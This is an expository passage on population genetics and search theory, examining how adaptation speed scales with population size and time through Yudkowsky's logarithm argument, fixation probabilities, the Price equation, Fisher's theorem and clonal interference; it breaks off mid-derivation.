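# How cumulative optimization grows with resources in evolution and other search processes

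## Speed, total and resources: the question and its basic concepts

A search process produces variants, keeps the better ones and starts again from those. Natural selection does this with living things, breeders do it with cattle and maize, and programmers use evolutionary algorithms to do it with candidate solutions to a problem. The momentary speed of a search is the improvement it makes per generation (or per round) at a given moment. Its total is the cumulative optimization those improvements add up to over a period of time.

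A large total is a poor guide to the present speed. *Evolution as a Population-Genetic Process* (2022), a textbook chapter, describes laboratory cultures of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* whose fitness rose by an average of 30% over 60,000 generations, at a diminishing rate. That averages 0.0005% per generation, but the early gains were faster and the later ones slower.

Speed and total both depend on resources, which are whatever the search uses, counted in individuals, generations, evaluations of candidates, or deaths and lost reproduction. The question is how speed and total change as each resource increases. Doubling the population and doubling the length of the search both require twice as many lives, but there is no reason to expect the same gain from each.

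### Yudkowsky's argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, gave a short answer in a blog post, *Life's Story Continues* (2008). The post was part of a debate with the economist Robin Hanson about how fast an AI could improve itself, later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). In the debate, the history of life served as a test case for ways of thinking about optimization.

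Yudkowsky broke speed down into the quality of the search neighbourhood, the resources, and the efficiency with which a given optimizer turns resources into search. The neighbourhood is the set of variants that the process can reach from its present state in one step, by a mutation for instance. His argument then comes to four claims:

1. If the benefits of new mutations follow an exponential distribution, momentary speed rises with the logarithm of population size.
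2. The rise stops once the population is large enough to explore the neighbourhood thoroughly.
3. If population size and neighbourhood variance (how much the reachable variants differ in fitness) stay constant, the total grows linearly with time.
4. Linear growth ends when the process reaches a bound on how much genetic information a population can maintain.

The logarithm was a rough estimate. "I'm not actually doing the math here, just sort of eyeballing," he wrote, adding that a laboratory could test it. He proposed it only for one mode of evolution, not as a law for every optimizer. Hanson's printed reply discussed how much new search space an innovation opens and did not address the arithmetic.

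The logarithm can be explained by assuming that the fitness benefits of mutations follow an exponential distribution. Suppose that half of all beneficial mutations raise fitness by more than 1%, a quarter by more than 2%, an eighth by more than 3%, and so on. A population that produces twice as many mutations can then expect its best one to be about one percentage point better, and a constant gain per doubling is logarithmic growth. However, this argument leaves out that the best mutation in a generation still has to escape accidental loss and spread, and that it may have to compete with other beneficial mutations as it does.

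The ceiling arises because larger populations mostly repeat the same errors. If each letter of DNA is miscopied once in 100 million copyings, a population of 100 million already produces an error at any given position about once per generation. Duplicates still help because any single copy of an error may die out by chance, so the ceiling is probably more a gradual flattening than a sharp stop.

Linear growth requires a stronger assumption, which Yudkowsky stated explicitly: "good points have better neighbors with same variance ad infinitum." Each improvement must leave the prospects for further improvement as good as before. The slowing in the *E. coli* cultures is what we would expect if this assumption failed. Yudkowsky also allowed that a search could speed up, because a larger stock of genes offers more places to make improvements.

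### The arithmetic of spending

Take the logarithmic claim at face value and write the momentary speed as a ln N, where N is the population size and a is a constant that depends on the neighbourhood. If nothing else changes, T generations yield a total of

a T ln N.

Doubling the time T doubles the total improvement, a T ln N. Doubling the population N adds a T ln 2. For a population of one million, ln N is about 13.8 and ln 2 is about 0.69, so doubling the population increases the total by 5%. Doubling the total through population size alone would require doubling the logarithm, which means squaring the population, from a million to a trillion.

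The same point holds when the total number of births is fixed. With 100 million births, a population of a million lasts 100 generations and reaches a total of about 1,400a. A population of ten thousand lasts 10,000 generations and reaches about 92,000a, nearly 67 times as much. The smaller population gets further because each generation builds on the last, while individuals within a generation are parallel attempts from roughly the same starting point.

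This is also why Yudkowsky warned against reading his logarithm as a law about totals. Returns diminish as each round gets larger, but this need not be true of the sum over rounds. If N stays the same and the search continues, it uses N times T resources, and total optimization rises in direct proportion to them.

The formula cannot hold for every N. For a fixed number of births, it gives the largest total adaptation when N is about three, but a population of three would hardly adapt at all. Beneficial mutations would almost never arise, and chance would determine whether those that did would spread.

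### Mutation, drift and recombination

A mutation is a heritable change in the genetic material, usually an error in copying. Selection works on both new mutations and standing variation, the heritable differences that were already in the population before selection began.

The selection coefficient, s, is a variant's relative advantage in fitness. A variant with s = 0.01 leaves one per cent more offspring than the alternative. Because fitness in this sense is relative, a better variant may replace a worse one without any increase in the number of animals, as when food is limited. A variant has reached fixation when every member of the population carries it.

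Chance interferes with this because parents with the same genes leave different numbers of young. In a finite population, these differences change the frequency of variants from one generation to the next, a process called genetic drift. Charlesworth (2022), in *Fisher's historic 1922 paper On the dominance ratio*, traces the name to the geneticist Sewall Wright. The statistician R. A. Fisher had called it the "Hagedoorn effect", after two Dutch biologists who thought it more important than he did. *The Population-Genetic Environment* (2021), another textbook chapter, treats drift as a problem of coin flips. If a variant has frequency p, one generation of random sampling in an ideal population of N single-copy genomes changes that frequency with a variance of p(1 − p)/N. For a variant at 50%, the typical change is 5 percentage points when N is 100 and 0.05 percentage points when N is a million.

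Real populations drift more than idealized populations of the same size. Some families are much larger than others, population sizes crash and recover, and genes are linked on chromosomes, so a beneficial mutation can be lost along with a harmful one nearby. Biologists therefore use the effective population size, Ne, which is the size of an idealized population that would drift as much as the real one. *The Population-Genetic Environment* puts the average bacterial species at around 10²¹ individuals, yet no species appears to have an Ne above 10⁹, and in some vertebrates it is about 10⁴.

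Selection can hardly act on a mutation whose effect is well below 1/Ne, where Ne is the effective population size, because genetic drift outweighs it. In a species with an Ne of 100,000, improvements smaller than about one part in 100,000 are too small for selection to use, while many bacteria can use much smaller ones. Population size therefore affects which improvements selection can use, as well as how often they arise.

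Recombination, the mixing of genetic material from different parents in one offspring, can separate a beneficial mutation from harmful ones in the same genome and bring two beneficial mutations together. Without it, beneficial mutations that arise in separate lineages cannot combine. The lineages compete until one displaces the others, which geneticists call clonal interference.

### How likely a mutation is to spread, and how long it takes

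Most beneficial mutations disappear. The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane worked out the odds in 1927, building on Fisher's method. While a mutation is rare, one can treat its carriers as a family that may die out. Suppose each carrier leaves a random number of offspring (in a Poisson distribution) with a mean of 1 + s, and let p be the chance that the family lasts. It dies out only if the line of every child dies out, which gives the equation

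1 − p = e^(−(1 + s)p).

For small s, the solution is close to p = 2s, so a mutation with a 3% advantage has about a 6% chance of fixation. Charlesworth notes that even a mutation with a 10% advantage, which is huge by natural standards, has about an 80% chance of being lost. A third of such mutations vanish in the first generation.

The 2s rule does not include population size, but when the effective size (Ne) is smaller than the actual size (N), the chance becomes 2s(Ne/N). The factor of 2 depends on how individuals reproduce. *Haldane's formula in Cannings models* gives the general rule as 2s divided by the variance in offspring number, and Krug (2018), in *Population Genetics and Evolution*, gets s instead of 2s for a model in which individuals reproduce and die one at a time. *Establishment and equilibrium levels of deleterious mutations in large populations* reports simulations that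 introduce a single beneficial variant into a population of 250,000, with 200,000 repetitions for each value of s. The results followed 2s closely while s was small and fell below it as s grew.

The time to fixation obeys a different rule. Once a mutation has escaped early loss, its frequency x grows by about s x(1 − x) per generation: almost exponentially at first, then ever more slowly as non-carriers run out. Krug adds up the time from a single copy to all but one and obtains, for large N, approximately

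2 ln(N)/s generations.

Half of that time is spent spreading from one copy to half the population, and half replacing the rest. In an earlier post, *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)* (2007), Yudkowsky calculated that with s = 0.03, fixation takes about 875 generations in a population of 500,000 and 768 in one of 100,000. A population five times as large therefore takes only about 14% longer. As Roberts and Josephs (2026) point out in *Summary statistics and approximate bayesian computation are comparable to convolutional neural networks*, the strength of selection matters far more, because s is outside the logarithm. Halving the advantage to 1.5% doubles the time in the larger population from 875 generations to 1,750.

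These figures are only rough. *Sweeps in time* uses a variant of the formula for organisms with two copies of each gene, 2 ln(2Ne s)/s, which gives about 690 generations for an effective population of 500,000 and the same s. The simple derivation is inaccurate at the start and end of a sweep, when there are only a few carriers or a few non-carriers and chance dominates. Charlesworth (2019), in *How long does it take to fix a favorable mutation*, treated those phases separately and found that fixation times can vary substantially from case to case even in very large populations.

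Together, the two rules make the effect of a larger population clearer. Suppose copying errors produce a particular beneficial change with s = 0.03 once in 100 million copyings. In a population of a million, the change appears about once in 100 generations and succeeds 6% of the time, so the average wait for a successful copy is about 1,700 generations. The spread then takes about 920 more. Doubling the population halves the wait and adds 46 generations to the spread. When waiting takes up most of the time, a larger population therefore speeds up adaptation much more than a logarithm would suggest. According to *Evolution as a Population-Genetic Process*, the rate of adaptation should in theory rise in proportion to population size when mutations fix one by one, but can rise as slowly as the logarithm of population size once many of them interfere with each other.

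### Units of improvement and units of cost

There are three common ways to measure what a search has achieved. Fitness is the natural measure for evolution. Gains in fitness multiply, so a hundred successive improvements of 1% increase fitness by a factor of 2.7, not 2, and it is often easier to add their logarithms. A fitness gain is also specific to an environment. The 30% gain in the *E. coli* cultures was measured in those culture conditions, and the bacteria might do no better than their ancestors in a gut.

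Breeders measure change in traits such as milk yield or height in standard deviations, the usual spread of the trait in the population. If cows in a herd give 8,000 litres a year on average, with a standard deviation of 1,000, a rise in the mean to 10,000 is a gain of two standard deviations. Selection intensity, which measures how hard the breeder selects, is the difference between the mean of the chosen parents and the mean of the whole population, also in standard deviations.

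The most abstract unit is the bit. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky proposed measuring how small a target a process has hit relative to the space of possible outcomes. One counts the outcomes at least as good as the one achieved, divides by the number of all possible outcomes, and takes the base-2 logarithm of the inverse. If only one random pick in a million would do at least as well, the result is worth about 20 bits. This number depends on the baseline, so *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a later review of such proposals, includes a default distribution in its set-up, which describes the outcomes to expect if nobody acts.

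Genetic information applies a similar idea to populations. It is the divergence, in bits, between the distribution of outcomes under selection and the distribution without it. Suppose that without selection a position in the DNA would hold each of the four letters equally often. If selection keeps it at A almost always, the position carries two bits. If mutation and drift are strong enough that A appears only half the time, and the other three letters split the rest equally, it carries about 0.2 bits.

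Bits do not convert to fitness at a fixed rate, since those two bits may be worth 10% more offspring or a thousandth of a per cent more. Mutation can also erase bits. Recurring harmful mutations lower a population's mean fitness, a reduction that geneticists call the mutation load. Above a certain mutation rate, called the error threshold, selection can no longer keep a favoured sequence in the population. The bound in Yudkowsky's argument comes from this kind of loss.

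Resources also need units. In nature, each individual is roughly one evaluation of one design, and the test is whether it survives and breeds. Selection makes a variant more common only if carriers of other variants leave fewer descendants, and the cost of selection measures how much of this variation in reproductive success the process uses up. For an algorithm, the resource is computing time, and a discarded candidate uses none beyond its evaluation.

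The same arithmetic applies outside biology, with optimization measured in bits and resources in evaluations. The best of 1,000 random designs is typically a one-in-a-thousand result, or about 10 bits. If a search instead splits the 1,000 evaluations into ten rounds of 100, each improving a separate part of the design and keeping the best version, it gains about 6.6 bits per round, or 66 in total. This advantage depends on the parts being separable, so that a good choice in the third round is still good after the tenth.

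## Why momentary speed depends on variance

Selection can act only on differences between variants. If every plant in a field left the same number of offspring, the next generation would be no taller on average than this one, apart from chance and mutation, and a bigger field would not change that. The theorist George Price put this relationship into an equation in 1970. Lagatta (2022), in *The Mathematics of Evolution*, notes that Robertson independently found the central formula while working on dairy farming.

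### The Price equation

Suppose that a population consists of several types. Type i has frequency q_i, trait value z_i (its height, say) and fitness w_i, the average number of offspring it leaves. If w̄ is the mean fitness, the share of the next generation that descends from type i is

q_i′ = q_i w_i / w̄.

If offspring are exactly as tall as their parents, only these shares change, and the mean height z̄ changes by

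Δz̄ = Σ (q_i′ − q_i) z_i = Σ q_i (w_i − w̄) z_i / w̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄.

The covariance, Cov(w, z), measures how far fitness and height vary together. It is positive if taller plants leave more offspring, and zero if fitness has no linear relationship with height. The evolutionary biologist Steven Frank sets out this derivation in *Natural selection. V. How to read the fundamental equations of evolutionary change* (2012). Offspring can also differ from their parents. If those of type i differ by Δz_i on average, the full Price equation is

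Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w Δz) / w̄,

where E is the average over all parents. The covariance term is the contribution of selection. The other term covers whatever happens in transmission, such as mutation or a change in growing conditions.

Suppose half the plants in a field are 10 cm tall and leave one offspring each, while the other half are 14 cm tall and leave three. Mean height is 12 cm and mean fitness is 2. The tall plants produce three quarters of the next generation, so mean height rises to 13 cm. The covariance between height and fitness is 2, and dividing it by mean fitness gives the same 1 cm increase. If poorer soil made every offspring 0.4 cm shorter than its parent, the total gain would be 0.6 cm.

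The equation holds for any population because it is only a way of dividing up a change. Lagatta reports that Nowak and Highfield criticized it as a mere tautology, while Frank considers its generality a strength. It certainly cannot predict evolution by itself, since somebody has to measure or model the covariance, which may be different a generation later. But it does show where variance comes in. A covariance equals a slope times a variance, so the contribution of selection is

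(slope of fitness on height) × (variance of height) / w̄.

Mean height can hardly change when all the plants are nearly the same height, even if each extra centimetre adds many offspring. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, finds the same structure in many learning algorithms. In these algorithms, the slope of performance replaces the slope of fitness, and a measure of the local geometry can replace the variance.

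### Fisher's theorem

When the trait is fitness itself, its covariance with fitness is its variance, so selection changes mean fitness by Var(w)/w̄. In the field, the variance is 1 and the mean is 2, which gives a gain of 0.5. Counting offspring gives the same answer, because in the next generation three quarters of the plants leave three offspring and one quarter leave one, for a mean of 2.5. The following two generations add only 0.3 and 0.13, because short plants become rare and the variance shrinks.

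This calculation assumes that offspring inherit all differences in fitness. In reality, some plants leave more seeds because they happened to grow in good soil. *The Price equation program* (2018) and *The genetical theory of multilevel selection* both deal with this by splitting fitness into a heritable part, g, and a remainder that is uncorrelated with it. The covariance of fitness with g is then just the variance of g. This gives the result that R. A. Fisher called the fundamental theorem of natural selection:

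change in mean fitness due to selection = V_A / w̄.

Here V_A is the additive genetic variance in fitness, the part of the variance predicted by adding up the average effects of individual genes. It excludes effects that depend on particular combinations of genes, because sexual reproduction breaks up those combinations. If differences in soil quality accounted for half the variance in seed number, the first generation's gain would be 0.25 instead of 0.5.

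*The causal meaning of Fisher's average effect* (2013) explains that the division by mean fitness applies when generations are separate. In continuous time, fitness is a growth rate, and the rate of improvement due to selection equals the variance, with no division.

For most single genes, the gain in mean fitness per generation is small. *Maternal-Offspring Interactions* derives this gain for one gene in a constant environment as the genetic variance in fitness divided by mean fitness. Suppose each copy of the favoured variant adds 0.01 to a fitness of 1, individuals carry two copies of the gene, and half of all copies are the favoured variant. The genetic variance is then 0.00005, so mean fitness rises by about 0.005% per generation. Doubling the effect of each copy would roughly quadruple this gain, because variance depends on the square of the effect.

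### Why mean fitness can stand still

Fisher wrote in 1930 that the rate of increase in fitness equals the genetic variance in fitness. *Wright's adaptive landscape versus Fisher's fundamental theorem* (Frank, 2011) describes how almost everyone read this as a claim about the total change in mean fitness. For forty years, commentators added conditions to make it true, such as random mating and no interaction between genes, and some showed that mean fitness could fall. Price pointed out in 1972 that Fisher had meant only the part of the change due to selection, and Ewens gave a full proof in 1989. *Causal attribution by the chain rule* describes the part due to selection as the change in mean fitness when gene frequencies change but the average effects of the genes are held constant.

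If fitness means growth rate, the total cannot keep rising, because a population that grew by 1% per generation for 10,000 generations would end up about 10⁴³ times its original size. Fisher therefore expected growth rates to stay close to zero. He thought the gains from selection were offset by what he called the deterioration of the environment, which includes changes in other organisms. *Host–parasite coevolution* quotes his view that evolutionary change in associated organisms probably matters more than change in climate. A host that becomes better at resisting a parasite may gain little if the parasite is also improving.

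The deterioration can also come from the population itself. *The purpose of adaptation* gives an example in which selfish individuals have more offspring than unselfish ones, but everybody does worse as selfishness becomes more common. Selection contributes positively to mean fitness, as the theorem requires, but mean fitness still falls.

Fisher's second equation gives the total change in mean fitness as the genetic variance in fitness minus one term for the deterioration of the environment and another for crowding. Grafen (2020), in *A simple completion of Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection*, rebuilt this neglected model for a trait whose optimum keeps moving, and included a supply of new variation from mutation. The population lags behind the optimum, and the lag grows until the population is moving as fast as the optimum.

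Suppose the optimum moves by 0.01 trait units per generation, an individual one unit away from it loses 0.02 in growth rate, and mutation adds 0.01 to the genetic variance each generation. In Grafen's equations, the genetic variance then settles at 0.5, and the population mean trails the optimum by 0.5 units. Directional selection raises the mean growth rate by 0.0002 per generation, and the movement of the optimum lowers it by the same amount. Mutation lowers it by another 0.0002 by scattering individuals around the mean. Selection against extreme individuals offsets this loss, but Grafen says Fisher's theorem does not include that contribution.

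In this example, mean fitness stays constant while the mean of the trait shifts by 10 units over 1,000 generations. If the original population were placed in the new environment alongside its descendants, the descendants would leave about nine times as many offspring per generation. Cumulative optimization can therefore be large even when mean fitness stays constant, if we measure it in trait units or by comparing descendants with their ancestors in today's conditions.

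### The breeder's equation

Breeders usually care about a trait such as milk yield and can choose the parents themselves. Their version of the same relationship is

R = h² S.

S is the selection differential, the selection intensity converted from standard deviations into trait units. The heritability, h², is the fraction of the trait's variance that is additive genetic, and R is the response, the change in the mean from one generation to the next. The equation follows from the selection term of the Price equation if offspring inherit, on average, a fraction h² of their parents' superiority and conditions stay the same.

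The herd has a mean yield of 8,000 litres and a standard deviation of 1,000. If yields follow a normal distribution and the breeder keeps the best fifth, the selected cows average 1.4 standard deviations above the mean, so S is 1,400 litres. With a heritability of 0.3, their daughters should average 420 litres more than the original herd. This requires bulls with the same genetic merit as the selected cows, and the breeder has to judge the bulls by their female relatives. With randomly chosen bulls, the response would be only 210 litres.

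The assumed heritability of 0.3 is not unusual. *Competition, Trait Variance Dynamics, and the Evolution of a Species' Range* (2021) cites typical heritabilities of about 0.3 for fitness-related traits in the water flea *Daphnia* and 0.18 in the fruit fly *Drosophila*. At 0.18, the herd's gain would be 252 litres.

Since S is the selection intensity i times the standard deviation σ, the response can also be written as R = i h² σ. Doubling the standard deviation at the same heritability therefore doubles the response. Stricter selection has a much smaller effect. If the breeder keeps one cow in 50 instead of one in five, the herd has to be ten times as large to supply the same number of parents, but the intensity rises only from 1.4 to 2.4 and the response from 420 to about 730 litres, which is less than double. The formula covers one generation, and how long the gains continue depends on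 how selection changes the variance.

### Limits on the speed of a trait

The covariance form also sets an upper limit on speed. A covariance equals the correlation between two quantities times both their standard deviations, and a correlation cannot exceed 1. It follows that

|change in mean trait due to selection| ≤ σ_z σ_w,

where σ_z is the standard deviation of the trait and σ_w that of relative fitness, meaning fitness divided by its mean.

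Suppose the chosen fifth of the herd have equal numbers of calves and the others have none. Relative fitness is then 5 for the chosen cows and 0 for the rest, with a standard deviation of 2. With that standard deviation, the selection differential cannot exceed 2,000 litres, however the calves are distributed. Choosing the best fifth achieves 1,400 litres, or 70% of the limit. Reaching the limit would require fitness to rise in a straight line with yield, but here a cow just above the cut-off has as many calves as the best cow in the herd.

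When the trait is fitness itself the correlation is 1, so the change equals the limit. García-Pintos (2024), in *Limits on the evolutionary rates of biological traits*, uses this to give a short proof of Fisher's theorem for populations without mutation. With mutation the limit needs a correction, because mutation can move a trait even if all types are equally fit. In García-Pintos's continuous-time model, a trait with mean Ā that has fixed values for each type obeys

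|dĀ/dt − f̄ (Ā_Π − Ā)| ≤ σ_Π σ_f.

Here f̄ is the mean fitness and σ_f the standard deviation of fitness. Ā_Π and σ_Π are the mean and standard deviation the trait would have after a round of mutation without selection. The term f̄(Ā_Π − Ā) is the contribution from mutation, and selection can add or subtract at most σ_Π σ_f. The mutation term depends on absolute fitness because mutations in this model are copying errors, so faster reproduction produces more of them.

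Suppose mutation lowers a trait by 0.01 units per generation, the trait's standard deviation is 1, and the standard deviation of fitness is 0.05. The mean can then rise by at most 0.04 per generation and fall by at most 0.06. If the standard deviation of fitness dropped below 0.01, selection could no longer stop the decline.

García-Pintos also adds genetic drift. A trait that varies more can respond faster to selection, but drift can also move it further. If the variances stay constant, the limit on change through selection grows in proportion to time, while the limit on change through drift grows with the square root of time. A period 100 times as long allows 100 times as much change through selection but only ten times as much through drift.

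Hoshino, Nagayama and colleagues (2023), in *A geometric speed limit for acceleration by natural selection in evolutionary processes*, separate selection and mutation in another way. They use the actual covariance between the trait and growth rate for selection, and apply a worst-case limit only to mutation. This often gives a narrower range than the general limit when selection is the stronger force. In their simulation, the largest possible growth rate was 100 times the largest possible mutation rate, and the new limit was tighter early on, while the population was still far from its steady state.

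These limits are theorems about models, and a population may evolve much more slowly than they allow. Both papers propose experiments but report no tests on living populations. García-Pintos's version is harder to apply to data because it requires knowing how the trait would be distributed if mutation acted alone.

Palpal-latoc and Vega (2026), in *Quasilocalization under coupled mutation-selection dynamics*, apply a similar separation to populations with very high mutation rates, such as viruses. They approximate the average squared speed at which selection concentrates the population on favoured types as

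(variance of the types' growth rates) × (1 − Σ p_i²),

where p_i is the frequency of type i. (Their growth rates include a correction for mutations that flow towards a type.) The factor 1 − Σ p_i² is the chance that two randomly chosen individuals belong to different types. It is zero when everybody is the same, so large differences between possible types are of no use to selection until several of those types are actually present. The approximation treats frequencies and growth rates as independent, which makes it unreliable once one type dominates.

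### The best of N candidates

The argument for logarithmic speed that Yudkowsky sketched starts from a different picture, in which a search draws N candidates and keeps the best. How much a larger N helps depends on the distribution of the candidates, and especially on its upper tail. As a rule of thumb, the best of N independent draws lies near the value x that one draw in N exceeds:

N × P(X > x) = 1.

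If the distribution has a maximum, the best candidate approaches it as the number of draws grows, and each further draw adds less on average. For values drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, N draws divide the interval into N + 1 gaps of equal expected size, so the expected best is N/(N + 1). With 100 draws, it is about 0.99.

For an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, the chance of exceeding x is e^(−x). Among N candidates, the expected number above x is N e^(−x), which equals 1 at x = ln N, so the largest value is roughly ln N. The exact expected maximum is the average time until the last of N light bulbs fails, if their lifetimes follow this distribution. The first failure comes after 1/N on average, the next one 1/(N − 1) later, and so on up to the last bulb. The sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N is close to ln N + 0.58, so every doubling of N adds about 0.69 to the expected maximum, whether the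 search begins with 100 candidates or a million.

The tail of a normal distribution falls off faster, roughly as e^(−x²/2), where x is the distance above the mean in standard deviations. The rule then gives x = √(2 ln N), which is somewhat too high because the approximation omits a factor that makes the tail thinner still. The formula gives 3.0 for 100 draws and 5.3 for a million, while the true expected values are about 2.5 and 4.9. Doubling N adds less as N grows, about 0.24 standard deviations at N = 100 and little more than half that at a million.

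Extreme values are much more common in a heavy-tailed distribution. If the chance of exceeding x is 1/x^a, the best of N candidates grows as N^(1/a). When a = 2, drawing 100 times as many candidates makes the best result about ten times as good.

| Distribution | Growth of the expected best | N = 100 | N = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | N/(N + 1), with a ceiling of 1 | 0.990 | 0.999999 |
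| Normal | about √(2 ln N) | 2.5 standard deviations above the mean | 4.9 standard deviations above the mean |
| Exponential | about ln N | 5.2 means | 14.4 means |
| Heavy-tailed, P(X > x) = 1/x² | proportional to √N | 8.9 means | 886 means |

Yudkowsky's logarithm is therefore correct for the best of N exponential draws, but it depends on the exponential tail. If benefits were normally distributed, the returns to population size would diminish faster, and if they were heavy-tailed, a large population would be far more valuable than he suggested. A small sample is not enough to tell which case applies, because it rarely contains values from the tail.

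Stretching a distribution to twice its standard deviation puts the best of N candidates twice as far above the mean, whatever N is. If the distribution is normal, a search that can make its candidates twice as variable without lowering their average quality gains about as much as it would by raising N from 100 to a million.

### Why real selection is not best-of-N

Natural selection lets many individuals besides the best one reproduce. Even the best new mutation of a generation usually dies out by chance, and a mutation that survives spreads slowly while others arise.

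The best performer also may not have the best genes. In a million cows with the same distribution of yields as the herd above, the top cow should give about 4,900 litres more than average. At a heritability of 0.3, her daughters by an average bull would exceed the mean by only about 730 litres. Much of her advantage came from good conditions or luck, and mating her to an average bull halves the rest.

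Keeping one individual is a wasteful use of reproduction as well. If only the best of 100 leaves offspring, relative fitness is 100 for one individual and 0 for the others, with a standard deviation of almost 10. The covariance limit would then allow a selection differential of nearly 10 standard deviations of the trait, while picking the best one achieves 2.5, a quarter of the limit. For the best of a million, the figure is about 0.5%, against 70% for a breeder who keeps the best fifth. The single parent also takes most of the herd's variation with it. In an asexual population all of it would go, and the next round would depend entirely on new mutations. (Best-of-N can make more sense in a search algorithm, where discarding candidates is cheap.)

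Fisher's theorem does not include population size, N. Populations of a thousand and a billion with the same mean fitness and heritable variance in fitness have the same expected gain from selection in the next generation. Population size affects momentary speed by changing that variance. The larger population will include rare beneficial mutations that the smaller one lacks, and drift takes longer to remove its existing variants.

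## How speed depends on population size without recombination

Laboratory cultures of bacteria and yeast often reproduce without mixing genes between parents, so a beneficial mutation can spread only together with the rest of the genome in which it arose. In small populations of this kind, the speed of adaptation is proportional to population size. In larger ones, it rises roughly with the logarithm of population size, and in the standard models it levels off only at sizes that no real population could reach.

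The examples below use a mutation that adds 1% to fitness (s = 0.01) and a beneficial mutation rate, U, of one per 100,000 genomes per generation. These values are realistic, since *Genetic draft, selective interference, and population genetics of rapid adaptation* (Neher, 2013) cites an estimate of about this rate for *E. coli*, with an average benefit of about 1%.

### One mutation at a time

A population of N individuals produces NU beneficial mutations per generation. A fraction of about 2s escape early loss, and each of these eventually adds s to the fitness of the whole population. The speed is therefore

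v = NU × 2s × s = 2NUs².

In a population of 1,000 individuals, a beneficial mutation appears about once in 100 generations, and one that succeeds appears about once in 5,000. The average gain is 0.0002% per generation, and doubling the population doubles it. These figures assume that a mutation's chance of success is 2 times its advantage. For cells that divide in two, Desai and Fisher's *Beneficial Mutation-Selection Balance and the Effect of Linkage on Positive Selection* cites a factor closer to 2.8 than to 2.

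This rule holds as long as each successful mutation finishes spreading before the next one starts. In a population of 1,000, spreading takes about 1,400 generations, much less than the 5,000-generation wait between successful mutations. As the population grows, the wait shortens in proportion while the spread takes slightly longer. The two are equal at about 3,000 individuals, when each takes about 1,600 generations. The size of the benefit, s, hardly affects this threshold because a larger s shortens both times by the same factor, but the mutation rate affects it much more.

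That makes it hard to say which regime a real population is in. Wilke compares two estimates of U for *E. coli* in *The Speed of Adaptation in Large Asexual Populations*. At two beneficial mutations per billion genomes, competition would become important only above 47 million cells, but at 59 per billion it would become important above two million. For Lenski's long-term experiment, Krug uses a later estimate of 1,700 per billion and a population of 33 million. Spreading then takes about 2,000 times as long as the average wait for the next successful mutation, so the experiment is far outside the linear regime. The estimates differ so much partly because researchers have to infer U from the mutations that win. Park, Simon and Krug (2009) point out in *The speed of evolution in large asexual populations* that the inferred value depends strongly on the distribution of benefits they assume.

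### When only the largest benefits win

When beneficial mutations spread in different lineages at the same time, the lineages compete and at least one must eventually die out. This is called clonal interference. R. A. Fisher and Hermann Muller both saw it as a disadvantage of asexual reproduction in the early 1930s.

Philip Gerrish and Richard Lenski published the best-known theory of this competition in 1998. They assumed that mutations differ in their benefits. To reach fixation, a mutation has to escape early loss, and then no fitter mutation may become established while it is spreading. If λ is the expected number of such rivals, the chance of meeting none is e^(−λ), so the chance of fixation falls from 2s to

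2s e^(−λ).

For exponentially distributed benefits with mean s̄, the expected number of rivals is

λ = 2NU ln N × (1 + s̄/s) × e^(−s/s̄).

NU is the supply of new mutations, and ln N comes from the time a mutation takes to spread. The exponential is the share of new mutations with a benefit above s, and the bracket corrects for the greater chance that mutations with larger benefits survive early loss. In a population of a million where the average benefit is 1%, a mutation with that benefit faces about 200 fitter competing mutations on average, which leaves it practically no chance. A mutation with a 5% benefit faces an average of 2.2 and has an 11% chance of outcompeting them once it is established. For a mutation with an 8% benefit, the chance is about 90%.

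Gerrish and Lenski's results took the form of double integrals, which are hard to interpret. Wilke derived simple approximations for large populations with exponential benefits. The average benefit of the mutations that reach fixation is about

s̄ [ln(2NU ln N) + 0.58],

and the number that reach fixation per generation is this same expression divided by ln N. Increasing the population from a million to 100 million raises the average winning benefit from 6.2% to 11%. The interval between winners shrinks only from about 220 generations to 170. Together these changes make the speed about 2.3 times as high, or 0.063% per generation instead of 0.027%.

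In this theory, the rate of fixation approaches a ceiling of s̄, here one mutation per 100 generations. A mutation takes longer to spread through a larger population, but the mutations that fix there also have larger benefits and so spread faster. In the limit, the two effects cancel. Speed keeps rising with ln N, without a ceiling, because the benefits of the mutations that fix keep growing. The rise slows further only in extremely large populations. Gerrish and Lenski concluded that speed approaches a finite limit, but Park and colleagues identify this as a mistake.

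Wilke tested the approximations by simulating populations of 10,000 to a million individuals with both beneficial and harmful mutations. The predicted speed agreed well with the simulated speed as long as the average beneficial mutation had a smaller effect than the average harmful one.

The theory's weak point is its assumption that all rivals arise from the original type. Suppose a beneficial mutation has spread to 100,000 members of a population of a million. These carriers produce another beneficial mutation about once per generation, and a lineage with two moderate benefits may beat one with a single large benefit.

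### Lineages with several mutations

These second mutations make large populations evolve faster than an early calculation suggested. In 1965, James Crow and Motoo Kimura calculated that when all mutations have the same benefit, the speed levels off in large populations. A later version of their argument puts the limit at s²/ln(s/U), or 0.0014% per generation in our example. Park and colleagues explain that this argument treats the second mutation in a lineage as if it started in the same situation as the first. But many of the second mutation's competitors still lack even the first, so its advantage is greater than s and it spreads faster. The formula therefore gives a lower bound on the speed in large populations.

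A better approach is to sort the population by the number of beneficial mutations each individual carries. Most individuals are near the average, with a few behind and a few ahead. As mutations accumulate, the distribution moves towards higher fitness at a steady speed while roughly keeping its shape. Rouzine, Brunet and Wilke (2007), in *The traveling wave approach to asexual evolution*, describe this as a travelling wave.

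The middle of the wave contains so many individuals that chance hardly matters there. At the front, a few individuals carry the most mutations, and the survival of their lineages depends on chance. Desai and Fisher call the front the nose, and Brunet, Rouzine and Wilke (2008), in *The Stochastic Edge in Adaptive Evolution*, call it the stochastic edge. Almost all mutations that persist occur there. A beneficial mutation in an average individual almost always dies out, because thousands of others are already fitter.

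By Fisher's theorem, mean fitness rises at a rate equal to the variance in fitness. Selection uses up that variance, so without new mutations at the front, the wave would collapse and evolution would stop. In a steady state, the front has to advance as fast as the mean. Desai and Fisher used this condition to calculate the speed for mutations that all have the same benefit s.

Suppose the newest mutants at the front carry q more mutations than the average individual. The class they come from is one step behind, so its advantage is (q − 1)s. This class escapes the worst of the random losses when it has roughly 1/s members, and it produces the next successful mutant when it has roughly 1/U. In between it has to grow by a factor of s/U. Growth at rate (q − 1)s takes

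τ = ln(s/U) / [(q − 1)s] generations.

The front therefore advances by s every τ generations.

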